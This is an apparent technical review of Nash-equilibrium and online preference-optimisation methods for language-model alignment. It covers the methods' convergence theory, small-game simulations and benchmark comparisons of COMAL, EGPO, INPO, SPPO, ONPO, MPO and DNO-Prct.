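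Occasional refreshes of the generator gave most of the benefit. In mathematics, refreshing it every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. In chat, refreshing it every 10 updates (s = 10) came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval but was seven points behind on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, and s = 100 was unstable. GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, scored about as well as online DPO in mathematics and slightly lower on most of the chat measures, so the loss function seems to matter less than the age of the responses.

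The runs still differ in two ways. First, some runs also moved the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generator, which loosens the KL penalty. Second, 1,500 updates pass over the 1,000 chat prompts about 47 times, so online training, which gets new pairs on each pass, has an advantage over any offline run that reuses its pairs. The comparison between s = 10 and s = 1 avoids the second problem and shows only a modest effect of freshness. None of these DPO runs involved a game, so they support on-policy sampling in general but not the search for an equilibrium.

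### When the policy determines its own data

Training on one's own responses changes the optimisation problem as well as the data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study SAIL, a method that maximises

J(π) = E[ log σ(β h(π)) ], with both responses sampled from π.

A change in the policy affects h for each pair, as in DPO, but it also affects which pairs occur. Take two responses, a and b, where everyone prefers a, with β = 1 and a uniform reference. If π gives a with probability p, then

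J = −log 2 + 2p(1 − p) log(2p).

J is largest at p ≈ 0.77, so the policy that maximises it still produces b almost a quarter of the time. DPO on a stored comparison would push p to 1. Here, the two samples are nearly always identical as p approaches 1, and an identical pair scores only −log 2. Producing b some of the time gives pairs of different responses, on which the policy can score well.

The feedback also makes J harder to maximise. Wu and colleagues assume that log-probabilities are linear in known features of length at most 1, apart from normalisation, and that every change in the parameters has at least a minimum effect on the policy. They prove that J is strongly concave, which rules out local maxima that are not global within the region where β times the parameters' distance from their starting point is below about 0.174. In that region, |βh| is at most 0.35, so the policy's implied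 win probabilities are at most 59%.

To extend the result to a larger bounded region, Wu and colleagues subtract γ KL(π_ref ‖ π). This penalty averages over the reference policy's responses, so it grows when the trained policy gives those responses low probability. If γ is large enough, projected gradient ascent comes within ε of the penalised objective's maximum after about (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples. However, the extra penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, so this maximum can differ from that of the original objective. The linear assumption fits training a model's last layer, which they include in their experiments, better than training the whole network.

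### Finding the equilibrium at inference time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) aligns a model's outputs at inference time without changing its weights. For each prompt, the Best-of-Nash algorithm draws N responses from the base model, compares every pair using a preference model, and solves the resulting N × N game by linear programming. It then returns a response sampled from the equilibrium mixture. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic mirror-descent updates and returns the average of the policies they produce. This average is practical to deploy because each policy is a list of N probabilities, whereas an average of many language models would be awkward to deploy.

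Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model. The universal coverage C_uni is one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. With at least 4C_uni log(2/ε) samples, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC_uni. The gap never exceeds 1, so with an error of 0.05 the bound is uninformative if there are more than six equally likely responses, and C_uni is extremely large for a language model.

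Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Suppose there are ten equally likely responses, ε is 0.02, and all of the preference model's error is in one pair. The model predicts that y₁ beats y₂ 57% of the time, but the true figure is either 71% or 43%. The best response is y₁ in the first case and y₂ in the second, so any policy has a gap of at least 0.07 in one of them. The same argument applies to training the weights against a fixed preference model, where new responses cannot correct the model's mistakes without new labels. With a scalar reward, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of coverage, and the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison.

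In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced 64 responses to each of 100 prompts per dataset. Comparing every pair of responses takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the chosen responses against reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
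| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both methods roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. These gains show that selecting among 64 responses works well, but not how much the equilibrium adds over choosing the response with the highest average win rate. The method also has to repeat its computation for every prompt, and it can't give a good response that the base model never samples.

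### The limit that stored prompts impose

The bounds of Ye and colleagues are on average exploitability over the prompt distribution. A policy could lose every comparison on 2% of prompts, play perfectly on the rest and have an average exploitability of 0.01. The bounds don't cover kinds of prompt that are missing from the dataset, however many responses the model samples to the others. Hosseini and colleagues give a bound for each prompt, but it depends on the preference model's error on that prompt, which is usually unknown.

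Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Fully online training on chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 32.0% to 62.8%, with GPT-4o as the judge, but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts gave 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on MATH-500. The mathematics prompts also used a different reward, based on checking the final answer, so the improvement on MATH-500 isn't due to the prompts alone.

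## Simulations of small games with a known equilibrium

In a game with three or ten possible responses, a few lines of code are enough to compute a policy's exploitability, which nobody can compute for a language model. Researchers can write down every win probability, solve for the equilibrium and measure the policy's exact distance from it after each update, so they can check a convergence claim directly. The COMAL, EGPO and MPO papers all include tests of this kind, and so does the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues.

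### COMAL's three-response cycle

In the COMAL paper, Liu and colleagues chose the preferences by hand: b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90%, and a beats c 80%. These figures add up to 260%, and a person without cyclic preferences can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so at least 60% of a real population would have to hold cyclic preferences. The only equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every method started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which loses to c 64% of the time and so has an exploitability of 0.14.

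One experiment used exact updates to compare mirror descent with COMAL. Another used sampled preferences to compare iterative DPO, iterative IPO, SPPO, INPO and COMAL, with enough samples per round to make the noise unimportant. The step size η was 0.3 throughout, and INPO and COMAL used β = 0.1. COMAL ran for 200 stages of 25 updates and replaced its reference policy after each stage.

Mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium. Iterative IPO and SPPO circled in much the same way. This was expected, because an exact IPO round is a mirror-descent step and SPPO's approximate normaliser is accurate to about 0.01 at this step size. Iterative DPO swung between policies that nearly always gave one response. INPO settled at a point some distance from the equilibrium, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

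Liu and colleagues plot these paths without giving numbers, but the game is small enough to calculate where exact updates lead and how fast they get there. The last column gives the change in the policy's distance from the point in question, measured in log-probabilities, once the policy is close to it.

| Method | End point (a, b, c) | Exploitability there | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|---|
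| Mirror descent | none | – | grows by 0.2% |
| INPO, β = 0.1 | 0.275, 0.280, 0.445 | 0.029 | shrinks by 2.8% |
| COMAL, β = 0.1 | 0.364, 0.273, 0.364 | 0 | shrinks by 0.5% |

COMAL converges in this run even though the settings don't meet the conditions of its convergence proofs, which suggests that those conditions are stricter than necessary, at least in this game. The inner loop has a proven rate only for step sizes up to 0.196 at this β, and the run uses 0.3. The convergence theorem for approximate solutions also requires very high accuracy from the first stage, but 25 updates only halve the distance to a stage's solution. As a result, each stage brings the policy about 12% closer to the original equilibrium, compared with 57% for a stage solved exactly.

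Liu and colleagues' explanation for DPO's swings is less convincing. They suggest that each round ends in a nearly deterministic policy, which the next round's data overturn. DPO produces such a policy when the data are unanimous, but no majority here exceeds 90%. With η = 0.3, an exact DPO fit changes the odds between two responses by less than a factor of four per round, so the swings presumably build up over several rounds.

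### Which equilibrium counts as success

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that earlier methods either diverge or converge to the solution of a modified game. Both statements are accurate. Mirror descent's last policy drifted away from the equilibrium, but the method's guarantee never covered the last policy. INPO converged to the regularised equilibrium, as it is designed to do, and the 0.029 in the table results from setting β = 0.1.

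A smaller β would have reduced that drawback. The next table shows the same calculation for regularised mirror descent, the update on which INPO is based, with the same starting policy and step size.

| β | Exploitability in the original game | Distance removed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues, who proposed MPO, show the same trade-off by plotting the paths of magnetic mirror descent. With stronger regularisation, the paths converge faster but to a point further from the original equilibrium. COMAL's simulation suggests that replacing the reference policy avoids this trade-off. With β = 0.01, INPO would have come much closer to the original equilibrium but would have needed far more updates.

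COMAL was the only method to reach the original equilibrium partly because the simulation omits Mirror-Prox and optimistic multiplicative weights. Liu and colleagues describe both in an appendix, and the last policy of each provably converges in the original game. ONPO later used the optimistic multiplicative weights update, while Mirror-Prox amounts to EGPO without the KL penalty. Near the equilibrium of this game, each Mirror-Prox update would reduce the distance to equilibrium by 0.2% at η = 0.3 and 7.5% at η = 2. Mirror-Prox evaluates two opponents per update, but with a well-chosen step size it would easily outpace COMAL as configured here.

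Wang and colleagues also measured duality gaps in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. The last policies of standard deep reinforcement-learning methods stayed far from equilibrium. Kuhn poker has hidden cards and several turns, and at equilibrium the first player loses slightly on average, so it is not a preference game. The result supports the general warning about last policies but does not test how any method handles a preference matrix.

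### EGPO's random games

Zhou and colleagues drew the win probability of each pair of responses at random between 0 and 1. With ten responses, only about 2% of such games have one response that beats all the others. A quarter of triples are cyclic, several times the rate Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. The games therefore test severely how well a method copes with cycles, but they are a poor guide to how often that ability matters.

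The experiments cover policies stored as a table of probabilities and policies produced by a small neural network. Some use exact updates and others estimate each update from 100 samples. The last column below shows how many updates would reduce the bound a hundredfold at EGPO's proven rate for exact tabular updates, (1 − ηβ)^T.

| Policy | Responses | Updates | β | η | Updates for a hundredfold reduction |
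|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | exact | 0.1 | 0.1 | 460 |
| Table | 10 | exact | 0.01 | 0.02 | 23,000 |
| Table | 10 | exact | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 23 million |
| Table | 10 | sampled | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2.3 million |
| Network | 100 | exact | 0.01 | 0.003 | 150,000 |
| Network | 100 | sampled | 0.1 | 0.001 | 46,000 |

The baselines were regularised mirror descent (called Online IPO 1), Online IPO 2, Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues left out SPO, SPPO and ONPO because those methods are designed to solve the original game. They were right to do so, since they measured the duality gap of the regularised game. The results are again curves, down to a floor of one millionth, and the written discussion covers only the exact tabular runs.

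In those runs, EGPO's gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, consistent with its theorem, and it was always among the fastest methods. Its lead was largest at β = 0.01, while regularised mirror descent did about as well at larger β. Nash-MD converged at a steady rate to a gap above zero, Nash-MD-PG converged only when β was large, and Online IPO 2 never reached a linear rate.

The straight line at β = 0.1 goes slightly beyond confirming the published theorem. For ten responses, the theorem allows step sizes only up to 0.047, and this run used 0.1. The result is consistent with the sharper inequality, which allows steps up to 1.67.

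The comparison with the other methods is not entirely even. Zhou and colleagues used the same η for every method at a given β and counted updates, but each EGPO update evaluates two opponents. Where mirror descent matches EGPO per update, it uses half as many opponent evaluations. They find mirror descent's performance notable, but a linear rate at these step sizes already follows from COMAL's theorem, with η = 0.02 almost exactly at the limit for β = 0.01.

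Nash-MD had a more serious handicap because Zhou and colleagues, following Munos and colleagues, fixed the reference policy's weight at 0.125 in the mixture that serves as the opponent. Nash-MD's theorem sets this weight to ηβ, which would be 0.01 for β = 0.1 and 0.0002 for β = 0.01. With a fixed weight κ, the updates stop changing the policy when the mixture, rather than the policy itself, is a regularised equilibrium, with KL weight β/(1 − κ) instead of β. In COMAL's three-response game with β = 0.1, the fixed weight would leave a regularised duality gap of about 0.0015, compared with about 0.00001 for the theorem's weight of 0.01. Much of Nash-MD's plateau therefore probably comes from the fixed weight, although Zhou and colleagues read it as confirmation of the theorem.

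Online IPO 2 differs from regularised mirror descent because it samples pairs from the current policy instead of uniformly. With ten possible responses, a response with a probability of 0.1% is therefore updated at about 1% of the speed it would be under uniform sampling. Using the same η for both algorithms does not remove this difference, though it can make them appear matched.

### Conflicting rankings

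Mirror descent ranks near the bottom in COMAL's simulation and near the top in EGPO's. The two results are consistent because Liu and colleagues (COMAL) ran mirror descent without a penalty and measured distance in the original game, while Zhou and colleagues (EGPO) added the penalty and measured the regularised gap.

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse the version of online IPO that Zhou and colleagues found slow, and prove that with exact gradients it converges at a linear rate to the regularised equilibrium if β is large enough. They warn that training may be unstable for smaller β. In a tabular game, however, sufficiently small exact steps converge from near the equilibrium for any positive β, because the preference term pushes the policy sideways relative to the equilibrium while the penalty pulls it closer. Any instability must therefore come from larger steps, noise or a distant starting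 point, and a small game could separate these causes. Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a pull towards a moving average of recent policies. They describe its results on synthetic games as competitive, which is a more modest claim than those made for COMAL or EGPO.

### From ten responses to a language model

With ten responses, uniform sampling includes any given response in about a fifth of all pairs, so strong opponents are sampled early. EGPO's loss relies on uniform sampling, which Tiapkin and colleagues call impractical for language models, where nearly every uniformly drawn text would be gibberish. In their own language-model runs, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at high temperature, and the simulations don't test that method.

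The neural networks in the EGPO simulations are also unusually flexible. Each takes no prompt and has about 1,300 weights for 100 responses, which is enough to adjust every probability separately. A language model cannot do this because it has far more possible responses than weights. Linear convergence in the small networks is therefore weak evidence about how fast a language model would converge.

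Both simulations take the win probabilities, or unbiased samples of them, from the true matrix. If a preference model in COMAL's game estimated b's chance of beating a at 70% instead of the true 90%, a method that solved the resulting game perfectly would end at (0.444, 0.333, 0.222), with a true exploitability of 0.089. That is three times INPO's 0.029, so one wrong entry can increase exploitability more than aiming at the regularised equilibrium does.

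The differences between methods also take time to appear. With COMAL's settings, mirror descent takes about 100 updates to complete a full circle. COMAL and INPO are the same algorithm for the first 25 updates, until the reference policy changes, so their results would be identical in a three-round run. Language-model training compensates with much larger steps, so the simulation no longer describes it. Liu and colleagues began training a language model with η = 500. An exact update of that size in the three-response game would overshoot the equilibrium so far that INPO would jump between nearly pure policies instead of settling.

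## Training runs on full language models by the methods' authors

Researchers evaluate a full language model by showing a judge responses from the trained model and from another model, and counting how often the judge prefers the trained one. These counts can support three claims, in increasing order of strength: that training improved the model, that it did so more than well-tuned iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples each round, and that no opponent can easily beat the trained model. The third claim is the only one about an equilibrium, and it has the least evidence.

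### What the benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests from five earlier test sets. The trained model answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with its own, so a score of 50% means that GPT-4 Turbo prefers each equally often. Because judges tend to favour long answers, most papers report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long. For example, the company Snorkel AI released a version of Mistral-7B trained with iterative DPO. Its answers average 2,736 characters, compared with 1,676 for the model it started from, and the adjustment lowers its score from 30.2% to 26.4%.

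Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions, many of them technical, from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo is again the usual judge, but it compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an older model.

In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues emphasise AlpacaEval because its length-controlled scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ratings from Chatbot Arena's voters. That correlation was measured across models of widely differing ability, so it doesn't show that AlpacaEval would rank two versions of the same small model, both trained on an AI annotator's preferences, in the order people prefer. The best INPO model, with eight billion parameters, scores 42.6% on AlpacaEval, above Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%, but on Arena-Hard it scores 37.8%, well below Claude 3 Opus at 60.4%.

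Liu and colleagues evaluated COMAL by comparing the trained models directly with one another on AlpacaEval's instructions. Instead of AlpacaEval's usual judge, they used the preference model that had labelled the training data. This measures the payoff of the game the models were trained to play, so it suits a test of the theory. But it can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes, because the judge makes the same mistakes.

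Scores against different opponents don't form a single ranking. In the A–B–C cycle, A beats B 90% of the time and C beats B only 30% of the time, yet C beats A. The COMAL results contain a milder case. Against the starting model, one version of INPO won 77.0% of comparisons and COMAL won 74.5%, but COMAL won 55.2% of its direct comparisons with that version of INPO. The gap against the starting model is small enough to be noise, so this result is more an illustration than proof of a cycle.

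Changing the judge matters just as much. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o lowered the AlpacaEval score of Lanchantin and colleagues' fully online DPO model by about 20 points. Scores on nominally the same test also vary between papers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before further training, has a length-controlled score of 22.9% in the SPPO paper, 24.8% in the INPO paper and 28.6% in the 2026 paper by Nan and colleagues. This spread is larger than some of the gaps papers report between methods.

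### The main runs

The table lists runs reported by Wu and colleagues (SPPO), Zhang and colleagues (INPO), Liu and colleagues (COMAL), Wang and colleagues (MPO) and Zhang and colleagues (ONPO). "SFT" marks a base model after supervised fine-tuning, and a dash means the paper's main text does not give the figure. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Method | Starting model | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Annotator | Rounds | Judge or test | Baseline | Result |
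|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60,000 | 5 | PairRM, 0.4B | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | iterative DPO | 28.5% against 22.3% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60,000 | 5 | PairRM, 0.4B | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | starting model | 38.8% against 22.9% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | – | 8 | 8B preference model | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | iterative DPO | 42.6% against 28.5% |
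| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B SFT | 64,000 | 5 | 8B preference model | up to 42 | the annotator | INPO | wins 51.3% (best checkpoints), 56.8% (last) |
| MPO | Gemma-2B SFT | – | – | 2B preference model | 3 | GPT-4o, safety questions | starting model | 79.5% wins, 9.6% losses |
| MPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | 30,000 | – | preference model | 4 | six academic benchmarks | starting model | average 33.95 against 33.16 |
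| ONPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 8 | 8B preference model | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | INPO | 42.8% against 35.3% |
| ONPO | Llama-3-8B SFT | – | 8 | 8B preference model | 5 | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | INPO | 48.6% against 44.2% |

All the trained models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The INPO and ONPO papers also list other developers' models of 70 and 141 billion parameters for comparison. SPPO, INPO and COMAL date from 2024, and their base models and judges are now old. Their results are still useful evidence about the methods, because a comparison within one paper doesn't depend on how good its models are by today's standards.

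The annotator is always another model, so these runs measure how well each method satisfies a preference model and how far that result transfers to a second model used as the judge.

### Better than the starting model

Every method improves on the model it starts from. INPO raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval score from 16.0% to 42.6%, and SPPO raised that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 16 points. Part of such a gain comes from the annotator and can be obtained without training the language model. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the Mistral model before SPPO training and used PairRM as the annotator to choose one, the score rose from 17.1% to 22.5%, nearly half of the improvement from three rounds of SPPO.

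Scores changed much less on tests with fixed correct answers. On six academic benchmarks, INPO raised the SFT model's average from 55.5 to 60.0, but iterative DPO also raised it to 58.8. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF, INPO raised the average only from 57.8 to 57.9. Four rounds of MPO on Llama-3-8B added 0.8 points on a different set of benchmarks.

MPO's safety run produced the clearest improvement. GPT-4o rated the trained model above its starting point in 51.8% of comparisons after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. The reported percentages all fit whole numbers out of 83, so the test apparently had 83 questions. Although that is a small test, 66 wins to 8 losses after the third round is far beyond chance. Separate cost models, which score how harmful a response is, also showed an improvement. However, a policy that refused nearly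 everything would also score well on a cost model, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the model stayed helpful.

Wang and colleagues repeated the run without self-play, using the same number of prompts. This version won 30.1% of its comparisons with the starting model, lost 15.7% and tied the rest. Counting ties as half a win, it scored 57%, while the full method scored 85%. They conclude that a policy trained under a general preference model can overfit to its opponent and that self-play is necessary to prevent this. A simpler explanation may be that a policy has little left to learn from a fixed opponent it already beats nearly every time, while a new opponent still provides a training signal. Under either explanation, the result is a good reason to update the opponent.

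In another ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed throughout training, and the model did clearly worse. They take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. But replacing the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which helps a model that starts out unsafe whether or not it approaches any equilibrium.

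### Better than iterative DPO

The SPPO paper makes the fairest attempt at this comparison. Wu and colleagues ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO themselves, starting from the same Mistral model as SPPO. All three methods used the same split of the prompts, about 20,000 per round, and the same scheme for selecting models. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

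| Round | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 22.3% | 20.1% | 28.5% |

With 805 instructions, sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so the methods are indistinguishable after one round. After the third round, SPPO leads DPO by six points, or by four if DPO stops after its best round.

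Snorkel AI independently trained a public model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and annotator as Wu and colleagues. It scores 26.4%, four points above their own third-round DPO model. SPPO leads Snorkel's model by only 2.1 points after the length adjustment and 0.8 points before it, so most of SPPO's apparent advantage over DPO disappears in this comparison.

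The tuning criterion may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues observe that iterative DPO and IPO tend to get worse on other benchmarks as they are optimised for PairRM score, so selecting DPO's settings by PairRM win rate favours the settings most prone to this problem. SPPO suffers less from it, which is a practical advantage and perhaps a more interesting finding than the final scores. SPPO also gets more information from the same annotator. Both methods train on the best and worst of five responses, but SPPO uses each response's estimated win rate, while DPO uses only which of the two ranked higher.

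The INPO paper reports a much larger lead, with less evidence that the baseline was well tuned. Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO, while they ran iterative DPO and SPPO according to those methods' published code. They describe no comparable search for either baseline. They started every method from the same SFT model and evaluated INPO's last checkpoint, without picking the best round. Their results with two annotators separate several possible sources of the gain:

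| Method | AlpacaEval, reward model as annotator | AlpacaEval, preference model as annotator | Arena-Hard, reward model | Arena-Hard, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | – | 32.8% | – | 29.2% |
| INPO without KL penalty | 35.4% | 41.6% | 33.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 37.8% |

INPO beats iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 14 points when the preference model labels the data and by nine points when the reward model does. The reward model's preferences contain no cycles, so an ability to handle cyclic preferences can't explain the nine-point lead.

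Zhang and colleagues attribute the further gain from the preference model to the fact that it does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. But the preference model is also more accurate than the other annotator on RewardBench, which tests how well such models pick the better response. A more accurate annotator would help even if every preference were transitive.

INPO's last-iterate guarantee depends on the KL penalty, but removing the penalty lowers INPO's scores by only one to two points. Three rounds are too few to test that guarantee. The remaining explanations for INPO's lead over DPO are the squared loss and the tuning.

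The INPO run also departs from the method's proof, which requires both responses in a training pair to be ordinary samples from the current policy. The run generated eight responses, held a knockout tournament, and trained on the overall winner and loser. Suppose a policy gives responses a and b equally often, and 60% of people prefer a. With a step size of 200, the exact update raises the log-odds of a over b by 20. If the annotator always picks the majority's favourite, the tournament nearly always returns a as the winner and b as the loser, and the loss targets an increase of 100, just as it would if everyone preferred a. COMAL and ONPO also train on the best and worst of several samples. This selection gives a clean training signal and probably helps the benchmark scores, but the resulting update differs from the one in the theorems.

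Later results make it harder to attribute INPO's 14-point lead over its DPO baseline to the loss function, because both methods are sensitive to tuning. In Nan and colleagues' runs, INPO with too large a step size scored below the model it started from. When Liu and colleagues tuned DPO as a baseline for COMAL, its win rate against the starting model ranged from 53.3% to 69.4% depending on the KL weight, a wider gap than INPO's lead.

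These DPO baselines also refresh their training responses only once per round. None of the comparisons above includes a DPO baseline that refreshes them as often as Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs do.

ONPO, from 2025, is the most recent method in the table. Zhang and colleagues report AlpacaEval gains over INPO of 21.2% and 9.9%, which are relative figures equal to 7.5 and 4.4 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, ONPO leads INPO by 4.4 points with Mistral and trails it by 0.6 with Llama. Both methods generate eight responses per prompt, but ONPO fits two policies to the data in each round, so it does about twice as much optimisation per round. The paper gives the number of rounds for ONPO but not for the baselines, so it is unclear whether the total budgets were equal.

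SPPO scores 38.5% in the ONPO paper but 32.8% in the INPO paper, even though both papers start from the same Llama SFT model, use the same benchmark and share several authors. With the higher score as the baseline, INPO's lead over SPPO would shrink from ten points to four.

### Hard for any opponent to beat

COMAL's run comes closest to testing this claim, because Liu and colleagues compared many checkpoints directly and trained for far longer than anyone else in the table. They split about 64,000 prompts into six parts and trained on one part per iteration, for three epochs each. COMAL and INPO ran for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. Each iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs, so a full run took nearly nine days, which is why they chose a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

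The run compared COMAL with one-round DPO and IPO, iterative IPO, and INPO with step sizes of 500 and 100. It did not include iterative DPO, so it doesn't help answer the previous question. INPO improved for about five passes and then declined, while COMAL kept improving into the sixth.

Liu and colleagues report results for both the best and the last checkpoint of each method. COMAL's best checkpoint won 51.3% of its comparisons with INPO's best (413 of 805), a margin that chance could easily produce. COMAL's last checkpoint won 56.8% against INPO's last, which is a clear difference. The main benefit of COMAL in this run was therefore stability, since a developer who validated INPO carefully and stopped in time would have had a model about as good.

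It is less certain that replacing the reference policy caused the improvement. COMAL shared its first 12 iterations with the INPO run at step size 500. When that run stopped making much progress, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference and also reduced the step size to 100. The smaller step size could make late training more stable on its own. The comparison doesn't include a run that reduced the step size at the same point but kept the old reference, which would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also chose when to make the change after seeing INPO's progress, and they didn't adjust the baselines in this way.

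The direct comparisons between the best checkpoints give lower bounds on exploitability, with the annotator's preferences as the payoff:

| Policy | Strongest of the other six | Its win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | INPO, step size 100 | 77.0% | 0.270 |
| DPO, one round | COMAL | 70.6% | 0.206 |
| IPO, one round | COMAL | 68.8% | 0.188 |
| Iterative IPO | COMAL | 55.9% | 0.059 |
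| INPO, step size 100 | COMAL | 55.2% | 0.052 |
| INPO, step size 500 | COMAL | 51.3% | 0.013 |
| COMAL | INPO, step size 500 | 48.7% | 0 |

The bounds for the first three policies are informative because a known opponent beats each of them by a wide margin. COMAL's bound of zero means only that none of the six other models beat it, and none was trained to do so. Liu and colleagues accurately describe COMAL's win rates as strictly above 50% against all the other checkpoints, but this doesn't establish the 50% guarantee against every policy that the theorem provides for exact updates.

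AlpacaEval also gives a lower bound on exploitability if it is treated as a game. Before the length adjustment, SPPO's final Mistral model wins 31.0% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, so the model's exploitability under GPT-4 Turbo's preferences is at least 0.19. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SPPO trained on PairRM's preferences and a judge may favour its own answers. But a small model also can't write many of the responses that would beat GPT-4 Turbo's, so its best achievable policy may lose to a stronger model most of the time, however well the training algorithm solves its game.

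## An independent re-implementation, and what a full-scale test requires

Each group in the preceding section tested its own method. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of one of these methods, DNO-Prct, the practical form of Direct Nash Optimization. The team found no earlier independent re-implementation of it. They worked at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, and ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, so the models and the judge are now old.

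Rosset and colleagues reported the original result in early 2024. They started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and used GPT-4 Turbo as annotator, teacher, judge and opponent. Three rounds on UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 10.8% to 22.6%, and six rounds on about 600,000 prompts raised it to 33.1%. Their abstract gives the larger gain as 26 points, but that is the difference between a raw starting score and a length-controlled final one. The gain is 22 points when both scores are length-controlled. In the three-round run, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six academic tests rose slightly.

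### One round of DNO-Prct

Each round uses a different third of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts. The model being trained, the student, samples five responses to each prompt. In the main runs, GPT-4o is both teacher and annotator. It writes an answer to every prompt in advance, then rates that answer and the student's five from 0 to 6 in a single query.

The program pairs each winner, a response rated at least 5, with every response rated at least two points lower. A student response needs only a one-point lead over the teacher's answer, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. The program adds up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and up to 15% of those from the round before that, then trains for one pass with the DPO loss. The reference policy is the model at the start of the round, and β is 0.1.

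Suppose the student's responses receive ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's answer receives 5. The 6 forms pairs with the 4, both 3s and the teacher's answer. The student's 5 and the teacher's 5 each form pairs with both 3s. This one prompt produces eight pairs, and the DPO loss gives them all the same target, whether the ratings are 6 and 3 or 6 and 5. Both groups acknowledge that the procedure is iterative DPO with a particular rule for choosing pairs.

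### Gains, length and cost

Tsai and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models and tested them on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4o was the judge, and the opponents were GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, so the scores are not comparable with those on the standard leaderboard. "LC" marks a length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Stage | LC, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | LC, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
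|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| | round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| | round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| | round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| | offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| Mistral 7B | start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| | round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| | round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
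| | round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| | offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 1,465 |

The improvement over the starting models is much too large to be sampling error, so the procedure does raise scores on other base models. According to this judge, the final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is not a statistically significant difference. It also scored above Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% against GPT-4o, although the two Llama models were not compared directly.

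It is much less clear whether DNO-Prct beats a good simpler method. The researchers trained offline DPO on UltraFeedback's stored responses, most of them from weaker models, without GPT-4o's answers or ratings. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO ended below the starting model after a search over only two learning rates, and they draw no conclusions about those methods. The study therefore has no working iterative DPO baseline.

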